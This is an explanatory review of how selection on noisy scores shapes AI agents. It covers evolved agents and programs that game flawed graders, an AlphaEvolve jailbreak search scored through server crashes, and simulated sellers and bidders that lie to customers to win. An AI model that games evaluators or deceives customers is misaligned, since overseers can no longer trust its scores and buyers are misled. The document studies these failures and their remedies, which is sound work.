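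Evolution could stall because the loop never produces a better skill. To check, the researchers had a model write 100 skills and tested each one 16 times on each of ten new command-line tasks. A randomly chosen skill led to success 49.2% of the time. With the best skill for each task, the estimated rate was 61.8%. But the same calculation would have given 58.4% if all 100 skills had been equally good, so the best skills' real advantage was only about 3.4 points.

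The next experiment tested whether a selector could find them, using another 100 skills and 11 tasks. The selector saw one attempt with each skill, and the researchers judged the skill's quality from its other attempts. Choosing by whether the attempt passed picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as a coin flip. Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%.

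This was a very hard test for a selector, because it has to guess when both attempts pass or both fail. Even if one skill succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, comparing one attempt with each identifies the better skill only 55% of the time. Real loops usually have more evidence because they add up results over many tasks.

Complete evolution runs are therefore better evidence. The researchers took eight runs for each combination of two methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, and two models. These runs had scored each new version on a single attempt at each of 18 tasks. The researchers then retested every version on the same tasks, aiming for eight attempts at each.

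According to the loops' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on the second test the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Each of the 18 tasks is worth 5.6 points, so the recorded gains amounted to passing one or two extra tasks. The second test used the same tasks, so the gains must have come from lucky attempts rather than from tasks that happened to suit the agent.

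All the runs began with the same agent, but by the final round, the true quality of agents from the same method and model had a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points. Zeng and colleagues compare this to a random walk, in which each lucky acceptance moves the agent in an arbitrary direction.

This makes it hard to tell which evolution method is best. In nine papers on such methods, the proposed method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included an error estimate. On Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, reliably detecting a lead of that size would take about 23 runs per method. With one run of each of four methods, the best method scored highest only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

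Drift between runs can occur without any single agent becoming more erratic. The paper wasn't designed to test whether individual agents became more erratic, but its data allow a rough check. On a test of spreadsheet tasks, the scores of agents evolved with SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA varied no more across repeats than the original agent's, for all six models. On Terminal-Bench with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the standard deviation rose from 3.0 points to about 4, but the original agent was tested only eight times, which is too few to measure this precisely. These results show no clear sign that repeated selection favored erratic agents.

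### Large shortcuts and small improvements

Some evolved agents did improve their scores by 10 to 40 points, far more than luck could explain. Zeng and colleagues traced these gains mostly to evaluation shortcuts by adding one sentence to the original agent's prompt and by repairing the evaluation. The table gives examples for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Test | Flaw in the evaluation | Reported gain | Gain from one sentence | Gain after repair |
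|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks (SpreadsheetBench) | It read every formula as an empty cell | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | It accepted only a bare whole number | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| Research math (LiveMathematicianBench) | One answer option was always correct when offered | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| Questions about Treasury documents (OfficeQA) | It omitted the instruction to give a bare value | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
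| Questions that need several sources (HotpotQA) | It rejected correct answers in different words | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

On the competition math problems, the original agent scored 11.5% with the flawed grader and 80.3% with the repaired one. It could already solve most of the problems, and evolution had mainly improved how it formatted its answers rather than its math. The better formatting does help users whose software needs a bare number.

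The research math test is more troubling. Its multiple-choice questions ask for the strongest statement that can be proved. Some include an option saying that one of the other answers is correct but a stronger result is possible. This option appeared in 85 of the 177 questions and was correct every time. When researchers added one sentence telling GPT-5.6 Luna to prefer it, the model chose it in only 27% of the cases where it was correct, compared with 92% with the evolved skill. The skill supported the instruction with a claim that the other options were "almost always deliberately understated", and repeated the instruction just before the final answer. The loop had kept both the shortcut and the wording that got the model to use it.

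The spreadsheet test shows why the size of the gain matters. Because the flawed grader read cells with formulas as empty, an agent could gain about 30 points by writing the computed value into each cell instead. In all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano, the agent learned to do this.

The repaired grader calculates formulas before checking them, but it can't handle some spreadsheet functions, so writing values was still worth about 6 points. On the 39 validation tasks, 30 points is about 12 extra passes, while 6 points is only two or three, which luck could easily produce. When the researchers ran evolution again with the repaired grader, only 2 of 12 evolved agents kept writing values, although 6 of the 12 had the rule somewhere in their instructions.

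The behavior was the same in both cases, but the gain stood out from the noise more clearly in one than in the other. Even the 6-point gain came partly from adapting to the grader.

Some large improvements were legitimate. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, two methods that change an agent's code raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points. One run gained 29 points by changing only the agent's memory, which had originally been limited to its last two steps. The gain on HotpotQA also remained after the repair, because the evolved agents had become better at finding relevant articles.

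Because the researchers wrote each sentence after reading the evolved instructions, the one-sentence test shows only that one rule was enough to reproduce most of the gain. The instructions may also have contained something else of value. The researchers found no shortcut in 4 of the 12 evaluations they audited.

### Programs that exploit their evaluators

A similar loop can evolve a program that solves a particular problem. A language model proposes changes to the code, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions serve as examples for the next round. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three such strategies, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, using 40 runs of each strategy on each of five problems, with 200 rounds per run.

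One problem was to order the 100 database transactions in each batch so that they would finish as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked that a schedule repeated no transactions, but not that it included all of them. The table shows the best program from each strategy on three batches, or 300 transactions in total.

| Strategy | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |
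| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |

The more work a strategy's best program skipped, the higher the strategy ranked, and the only program that did the whole job came last. The extreme exploit appeared in 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs. If 5% of runs produce it, a researcher has a 5% chance of seeing it in one run, 14% in three runs and 87% in forty. This is the same rare-exploit problem as in best-of-n, but with whole runs instead of single outputs.

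Exploiting runs can also inflate the average. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run, more than either rival. If its two exploiting runs each scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, less than either rival's average.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this kind, has had problems with both luck and shortcuts. Kramár and colleagues used it to search for better probe designs, generating and testing about 2,500. The final design had a test error of 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for the starting design, but the test results improved less than the validation scores had suggested. The researchers think much of an early jump in those scores came from lucky seeds, and they reduced the noise by training each design with several seeds.

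The team also used AlphaEvolve to look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safeguards. In early runs, some evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the servers. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, so a crash earned a high score. Counting missing responses as failures reduced the problem.

Mathematicians have seen similar behavior. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve couldn't edit the evaluator, but one participant's evolved program got around this by creating its own type of list and redefining what "length" meant for it. If an evaluator scores a solution by the length of a list, such a program can set that length to any number. Another participant said that often, when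 an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating".

The study describes such exploits as frequent but doesn't give a rate. It relies on interviews, messages and usage records, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. It also doesn't compare longer searches with shorter ones, which would be necessary to test whether more selection causes more cheating.

### When variance is worth seeking

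Sometimes people only need one good result. A mathematician looking for a better geometric construction can discard a thousand failures and publish the one success. If a computer can check each construction exactly, the scores contain no evaluation noise, so the top-scoring construction is as good as its score indicates.

High variance is an advantage when selection keeps an exactly measured object rather than the agent that produced it. The steady and volatile agents from the theory section have average scores of 0 and −0.5, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If those scores were exact measurements of objects the agents produced, the best of 50 objects would score about 2.2 on average from a steady agent and about 4.0 from a volatile one. The company in the original example lost out because it put the winning agent back to work, and the agent returned to its poor average. A mathematician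 who keeps the best object avoids this problem because the object's score stays the same.

Oved and colleagues' results show this pattern on another problem, planning cheap data transfers between cloud regions. The evaluator for this problem always gave the same program the same score.

| Strategy | Expected score from one run | Best score in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
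| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX is the worst choice for a user who can do only one run and the best for a user who can do 40. This is fairly direct evidence of selection favoring a more variable strategy, which is what the user wants here. But each strategy had only one set of 40 runs, so one or two exceptional runs may have decided the last column.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a mathematical object. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score was the quality of the best object it found. A program that failed most of the time could still contribute if it occasionally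 found something better.

The researchers also found that using only the most capable language models sometimes gave worse results than occasionally mixing in cheaper ones. They suggest the cheaper models' ideas, though usually worse, add useful variance. On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published result was to run a cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

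One of the successes concerned *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible. In a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, AlphaEvolve found a set of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for every prime p that is one more than a multiple of 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. It slightly refines the best previous result. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a proof of the formula, and AlphaProof turned it into a version that the proof checker Lean could verify. The evaluator had measured the construction only for particular primes, while the proof covers all of them.

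An evaluator that returns the same score every time can still miss part of what matters. Georgiev and colleagues also saw cheating, for example when an evaluator checked a condition such as positivity at only a limited number of points. A function can be positive at all of those points and negative in between. A wide search is good at finding such gaps, so seeking variance makes sense only if the evaluator checks the whole claim.

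Agent evolution rarely meets these conditions. Developers want an agent that will do well on future tasks but can estimate that only from noisy trials. Zeng and colleagues note that program evolution has steadily accumulated gains in areas such as code for graphics chips, where the same program can easily be scored many times. Their experiments don't show whether noise also limits that kind of evolution.

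### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to test the final winner on new questions. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't improve it. In the evolution runs that Zeng and colleagues re-tested, developers would have learned from such a test that the agents hadn't improved, but only after the loop had used up its budget. A test also stops giving unbiased estimates once someone uses it to choose among candidates.

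*BRIDGE* (2026) describes several ways developers can reuse data more carefully if new questions are scarce. Cross-fitting uses separate data for choosing a model and for judging it. Nested cross-validation repeats the whole selection on different parts of the data, which estimates how well the selection procedure works rather than how good the deployed model is.

Repeating the tests during evolution can improve the agent itself. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite 16 times, averaging 16 attempts at the validation tasks for each candidate instead of using one. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary agent would sometimes get a lucky score of, say, 80%. Later candidates then had to beat that score, and evolution stalled within four rounds. Averaging made such lucky scores rarer but required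 16 times as much validation.

Another way to prevent a lucky old score from blocking progress is to retest the current agent alongside each candidate. *PACE* (2026) proposes a rule that runs both on the same tasks and accepts the candidate only when the evidence in its favor is strong enough. The rule measures this evidence with an *e-process*, which works like a gambler's account that grows when the candidate does better and shrinks when it does worse. If the candidate is really no better, the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Foster and Young's test for fund managers relies on the same kind of limit.

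Because the limit holds at every moment, the developer can keep checking and stop as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary test requires the developer to fix the number of tasks in advance, and too few will miss small gains while too many will waste money. In the *PACE* experiments, an ordinary paired test did equally well when the improvement was obvious. A stricter rule that corrected for the long series of decisions sometimes rejected the real improvement.

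The 5% limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run. If a loop tests 20 useless candidates and the decisions are independent, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64%.

A careful rule also can't make up for a lack of data. Suppose two agents get different results on 20% of tasks, and one is truly 2 points better. An ordinary test at the 5% level would need about 4,000 paired attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This may help explain why Hu and Tang found that more careful acceptance rules did no better over whole runs than keeping the top scorer. Unlike the 16-fold repetition, those rules gave the loop no additional information.

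Less noisy signals might help. Zeng and colleagues measured how often an agent's checks of its own work would clearly show a failure. The noise variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times lower than that of the pass-or-fail result, so it can reveal changes in behavior that don't show up in final scores. But an agent that checks its work more clearly doesn't necessarily solve more tasks, and the researchers recommend using the measure for diagnosis, not selection.

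These statistical remedies don't remove shortcuts. Developers have to repair the evaluator to do that, possibly more than once. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the spreadsheet test, the grader still compared only the final values, so an agent could pass by writing a number where the user had wanted a formula. One evolution method gained 11 to 13 points on tasks that asked for a formula, compared with 3 to 4 points on the rest.

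Some loopholes are easier to find before an expensive run. The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied includes a second AI system that checks each new experiment for known types of exploit. It caught many common exploits, but new ones still emerged during the search, and one participant said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run and tracking measures that the run isn't optimizing. If those measures lag behind the score, developers can look for the cause before starting a larger run.

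Repairing the evaluator doesn't make small improvements easier to detect. When Zeng and colleagues evolved agents from scratch with repaired versions of the spreadsheet and Treasury tests, the methods that rewrite text gained at most 1.9 points in seven of eight cases. The exception was a gain of 5.8 points on the spreadsheet test, where the evolved agents had learned to avoid functions that the repaired grader couldn't calculate.

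## Simulated competition: do deceptive agents win?

Agents evolved on a benchmark compete for points from a grader, while agents that sell goods or bid for contracts compete for customers, and lying to those customers may help them win. Outsiders rarely know enough about a real seller to catch its lies, but researchers running a simulation write the facts themselves, so they can check every claim.

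### Training on the messages an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. This amounts to best-of-n with n = 2, followed by training on the winners, so selection changes the model's weights. In another version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

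The researchers compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. The table shows the results of training on both choices and comments. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its comparisons with the original.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate, in points | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
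| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8%, 5.5% |

In one misleading pitch, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Both models' campaign statements also became more populist, which El and Zou count as misconduct, and the models' posts encouraged harmful behavior slightly more often.

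The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from training on choices alone with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from training on choices and comments. With choices alone, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41% of Llama's pitches, or about one extra pitch in 1,024.

Some of these changes are too small to trust. When GPT-4o checked the original Llama's pitches three times, its estimates ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so a rise to 2.6% could be noise in the judging. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much clearer, because all three estimates were below 2% before training and above 4.6% after. Llama's posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate.

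The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. The trained models gained even more on average, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in sales wasn't limited to simulated customers. But the experiment didn't test whether people liked the false claims or the livelier writing. The simulated audience saw only the two messages and had no way to check them. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

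### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for a client's business in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile listing its true costs, skills and limits. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One agent needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can promise everything the client wants without lying.

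GPT-4o played the client, which saw only the bidders' statements and never learned whether they were true. GPT-4o was also the auditor, which compared the statements with the private profiles and counted the lies. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once. The table shows the results for agents whose instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Win rate, before and after | Lies per session, before and after |
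|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 3.6, 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 3.0, 3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2%, 32% | 3.5, 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 3.5, 3.9 |
| Grok-4 | 10%, 40% | 3.3, 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 3.1, 3.5 |

All six models won more often and lied more. But win rates rose at least fourfold while the number of lies rose by only 3% to 16%, so extra lying can hardly explain most of the gain. The lies may have become more convincing, or the bids may have improved in other ways. The starting win rates are also suspicious, because the client had to choose one of the two bidders, yet both bidders' reported win rates were between 0% and 12%.

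Ying and colleagues also tested instructions that openly allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves. The bidders lied more, but their win rates did not reliably rise. In seven pairings of different models, the first bidder never won more often with this permission than without it. Kimi-K2, for example, told 4.2 lies per session instead of 3.1, and its win rate against Qwen3-Max fell from 80% to 66%.

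The researchers conclude that restrained lying works better than constant lying. But both bidders were allowed to lie, and their win rates always average 50%, so this comparison can't show whether lying helps a bidder win. When Qwen3-Max's win rate against Kimi-K2 rose from 20% to 34%, for example, Kimi-K2's fell by the same amount. Allowing only one bidder to lie would be a better test.

In a smaller experiment with three models and ten scenarios, some agents rewrote their instructions after a warning not to lie. These agents still won often, and Gemini won every contest. But Gemini and Kimi told more than five lies per session, versus about 3.7 for agents that weren't warned, although they told them in fewer turns. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an honest bidder would do.

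The researchers then tested instructions developed in one scenario in nine others. Qwen won all of these contests using instructions developed with encouragement to deceive, and 67% using instructions developed with the warning not to lie. Agents with their original instructions won 11% to 22%, so even the strategies developed under the warning worked fairly well in new scenarios.

### Selection without learning

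Ying and colleagues studied individual agents changing their own behavior, without removing the losers or copying the winners. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied agents that did not adapt individually, but removed the losers and copied the winners. Their market contained 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them.

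In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If an agent went bankrupt, the simulation replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was an altered copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even. The other instead charged 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) of output, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. Agents initially got 37% of answers right and used about 310 tokens. At those averages, an agent in either market would lose over 200 units a round and go bankrupt in about five rounds.

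A control group had no payments, and the simulation replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Market | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Writing out the working takes tokens but helps the model get the answer right. Prompts that suppressed the working, including one that began "You are a silent calculator", saved money, so they spread, and accuracy collapsed. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every agent in the final population descended from a single original prompt.

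The control group shows that copying itself didn't cause the collapse. With random replacement, accuracy tended to rise, though not by a statistically significant amount. The token charge produced the opposite result.

Each agent in the arithmetic market kept the same prompt until it left, so only the mix of agents changed and no individual agent learned to cut corners. In the bidding experiment, by contrast, many of the agents' reflections described a deliberate choice to deceive. A monitor looking for such plans would have found none in the arithmetic market, where the agents had no information that a careless answer could be profitable. Someone would have had to check the answers to notice the problem.

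This experiment shows that selection can make agents worse in a way nobody intended or rewarded. It doesn't show selection for deception, because a wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, which they chose partly because accuracy could rise or fall.

### A tournament that harmful agents lost

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counterexample. Ten models competed for karma (points based on upvotes) by posting memes about real news events. In each round, an agent chose a meme and an online community to post it in. Some memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs, mocked people's disabilities or presented invented claims as fact. Agents were warned that such posts had a 30% chance of being removed and that a removal would reduce their karma.

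The table shows the top three and bottom two agents. The last column is each agent's average gain per round divided by the standard deviation of its gains, so a higher number means steadier returns.

| Place and model | Final karma | Harmful choices | Steadiness of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% | 2.27 |
| 2. GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% | 1.11 |
| 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% | 2.44 |
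| 9. Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% | 0.35 |
| 10. Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% | 0.27 |

The three agents with the fewest harmful choices took the top three places. A developer who kept only those three would have cut the average share of harmful choices from 46% to 22%. The harmful strategy was also more volatile. Judging from the figures, Gemma3-27B's gains varied more than twice as widely as the winner's, so its low steadiness score wasn't just due to its low average.

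The ranking could partly reflect ability, since stronger models may also be better at matching memes to communities. Sakib and colleagues therefore estimated how each agent would have done without its harmful choices, replacing the result of each harmful choice with the agent's average result from good harmless memes. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more karma, with Gemma3-27B gaining about 25,000.

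The scoring rules explain much of this. If a meme has a base value of b, a harmless post in the right community earns 6b. A harmful post also earns 6b if it stays up, but loses 4b if moderators remove it. Its average payoff is

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

Harmful memes had higher base values than good harmless ones, averaging 850 compared with 757, but the difference didn't make up for the removals. In all 98 events, the best harmful choice had a lower expected payoff than the best harmless one, so the rules favored harmless agents from the start. With a 10% chance of removal, the harmful choice would have been worse in only 70 of the events.

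Even under the actual rules, a short tournament could have favored harmful agents. With average base values, a harmful post that stays up earns 5,100 karma, and a harmless one earns 4,542. Over one round, an agent that always posts harmful memes would therefore have a 70% chance of beating one that never does. That chance would fall to 17% over five rounds and 0.2% over 25. But if ten agents of each kind competed for five rounds, there would be an 84% chance that a harmful agent came first, because at least one would probably have had no posts removed.

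The penalty affected the ranking but didn't seem to deter the agents. They made harmful choices in 63% of rounds that followed a removal and 35% of rounds that followed a clean round. This doesn't show that removals encouraged harm, because the agents that made the most harmful choices also tended to have more removals. Raising the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50% was a better test of deterrence, and harmful choices didn't fall.

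Competition can lead agents to misbehave even when misbehaving makes them less likely to win. In a test with three models, adding a rule that eliminated agents for missing a karma target raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even though the rule didn't make those choices advantageous. Simply telling agents to earn as much karma as possible had no such effect.

### Whether misconduct costs the agent anything

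The studies disagree less once the penalties are set beside the results.

| Study | Cost of misconduct or error to the agent | What changed or decided success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | None | Training changed the weights | Success rose, usually with more misconduct |
| Ying and colleagues | None | Agents rewrote their instructions | Wins and lies both rose |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, token charge | None | Profitable prompts spread | Accuracy fell |
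| Pilgrim and colleagues, fine for errors | 500 units | Profitable prompts spread | Accuracy rose |
| Sakib and colleagues | Possible removal and lost karma | Karma decided the ranking | The least harmful agents finished highest |

In the sales and bidding simulations, a false claim could win a customer and brought no later penalty, much like a loss that falls outside the scoring period. In the meme tournament, removals counted against the final score. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that such rules matter, because both markets used the same model and original prompt. But the markets differed in both the fine and the token charge, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the fine.

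### A warranty for buyers

A more direct test would compare two markets that differ only in whether lying is penalized. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with a simulated online shop. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers over ten rounds, with five runs of each version. Sellers could make high- or low-quality goods and advertise either kind as high quality. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying.

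An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a high-quality item and $1 for a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality item as a high-quality one earned $6. In one version of the market, buyers could respond only by leaving ratings. In the other, sellers could also offer a warranty by putting down an $8 deposit on an item advertised as high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller would then lose the deposit, turning the $6 gain into a $2 loss.

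If buyers challenge a false warranty with probability p, the seller earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars by lying. When p is above one quarter, an honest high-quality sale pays better.

Adding warranties reduced deceptive sales from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from 13% to 3% of all sales. Total seller profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and the buyers' total benefit nearly doubled. This supports the idea that penalties change which behavior succeeds, but the accounts suggest a more complicated explanation. With warranties available, the average run had 364.6 honest high-quality sales, 83 honest low-quality sales and 14 deceptive ones. Their profits add up to

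364.6 × $4 + 83 × $1 + 14 × $6 = $1,625.40

This is exactly the reported total, so the remaining lies each earned the full $6. The buyers' total also matches a market in which no challenge succeeded. Sellers probably left the warranty off their false listings. Buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all, with or without a warranty.

The warranty therefore seems to have made sellers choose honesty more often without making liars earn less. Almost the reverse happened in the meme tournament, where the penalty lowered harmful agents' scores but didn't change their choices. Someone who ranked these sellers by profit per item could still have picked a liar. The warranty would change the ranking only if buyers refused items advertised as high quality without one. Lei and colleagues' theory predicts that honest sellers would then offer warranties, and sellers who lied without offering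 one would find no buyers.

The researchers also showed the sellers messages about economic pressure. Warranties reduced deceptive sales from 7.4 to zero per run when the message was about higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it was about debt. When it was about a price war, warranties reduced them only from 9.8 to 8.0, a small change compared with the variation between runs. The platform set all the prices, so the price war existed only in the message.

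Ratings did little to penalize deception in this market because every item sold anyway. A seller who spent the whole budget on deceptive goods could earn $54 a round, compared with $16 for one who sold only honest high-quality goods. But GPT-4o's sellers lied in only 13% of sales without warranties, far less often than the incentives would predict. However, the simulation never replaced the less profitable sellers. If it had replaced them with copies of the most profitable ones, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, the deceptive strategy might have spread.

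### Prompted roles and model judges

These simulations leave out much of what might restrain or encourage a real seller, such as long relationships, lawsuits and customers who share their experiences. In the bidding contests, the researchers also gave every agent the goal of persuading the client, and some of their instructions ranked ethics below winning. An agent that lies under those instructions is partly obeying them, so its lies are weak evidence of what the same model would do in an ordinary sales job.

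Three of the studies used models to help identify misconduct. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 20 messages for each kind of misconduct. The judgments matched on 18 of 20 messages for four kinds and 16 of 20 for encouragement of harmful behavior. Agreement was good, but most of the measured rates were below 10%, so even a few false alarms per hundred messages could noticeably inflate them. GPT-4o might also have wrongly flagged more messages if training made the writing bolder.

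In *MemeEconomy*, GPT-5 labeled the memes, and human reviewers mostly agreed with its labels. But when the researchers looked more closely at 380 of the agents' "harmful" choices, they judged only 152 to be harmful and the other 228 merely edgy. The arithmetic and warranty experiments avoided this problem because the program already had the right answer or the true quality of each item.

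## AI agents trading in live markets

Since 2025, companies and universities have given AI agents trading accounts in live markets and ranked the agents by profit. The agents take very different amounts of risk, and luck affects every result, so if selecting on noisy outcomes favors high-variance agents, these rankings should show it.

Much of the difference in risk comes from *leverage*, which means taking a position larger than the money behind it, so that gains and losses both multiply. With 20 times leverage, $1,000 controls a $20,000 position. A 1% rise in price earns $200, and a 5% fall would lose the whole $1,000. Shortly before that point, the exchange closes the position by force, which traders call *liquidation*.

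### Alpha Arena's first season

The AI company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each on October 18, 2025, and let them trade until November 3 in a contest called Alpha Arena. They traded contracts on six cryptocurrencies and could bet on a price rising (going *long*) or falling (going *short*). According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every model was given the same instructions to maximize profit and new price data every two or three minutes, with no news or human help. Leverage was capped at 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

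In one trade that Nof1 describes in detail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth about $10,300 and used leverage to buy about $67,000 of bitcoin. The price rose 2.6%, which added $1,755, or 17% of the account. A fall of just under 4% would have triggered liquidation, although Claude had planned to sell well before the price fell that far.

The table shows the final balances posted by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as given in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025). Sina reported different figures for four of the models, but the same models came first, second and last.

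| Model | Final balance | Return | Return according to Sina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% | −62.7% |

The ranking depended heavily on the end date. Around October 27, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. ForkLog reports that DeepSeek's profit exceeded $13,000 at one point but had fallen to $489 by the end. Azhang wrote that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end".

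Nof1 warned during the contest that "early successes may be the result of luck". It had seen the rankings change between test runs before the launch.

Qwen's win fits the idea that profit rankings favor risk-takers. In the test runs, it consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. This was partly because Nof1's instructions tied position size to the model's stated confidence, and Qwen routinely stated the highest. Stated confidence seemed unrelated to trading results.

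But one winner among six is very little evidence, and smaller positions didn't protect the others. GPT-5 reported the lowest confidence and still finished last. By Sina's count, Gemini made 238 trades to Qwen's 43, and it paid fees on every one.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated traders with no skill, who traded the same six cryptocurrencies at random with similar leverage and about as many trades. Random trading matched the best model's mid-contest profit in about 10% of cases. If six independent random traders each had that chance, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did as well. The models' final results also looked no better than random.

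### Later contests

Nof1 ran a follow-up, Season 1.5, from November 20 to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks, with $10,000 for each of four contests. One contest was a baseline, one enforced strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' balances and ranks, and one removed the limits on leverage.

Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 34.6% in the contest that showed rivals' ranks. Sina reports that Grok returned 12.1% over all four contests, which implies an average of about 4.6% in the other three. Quoting only the best of the 32 results would have greatly overstated how well Grok usually did.

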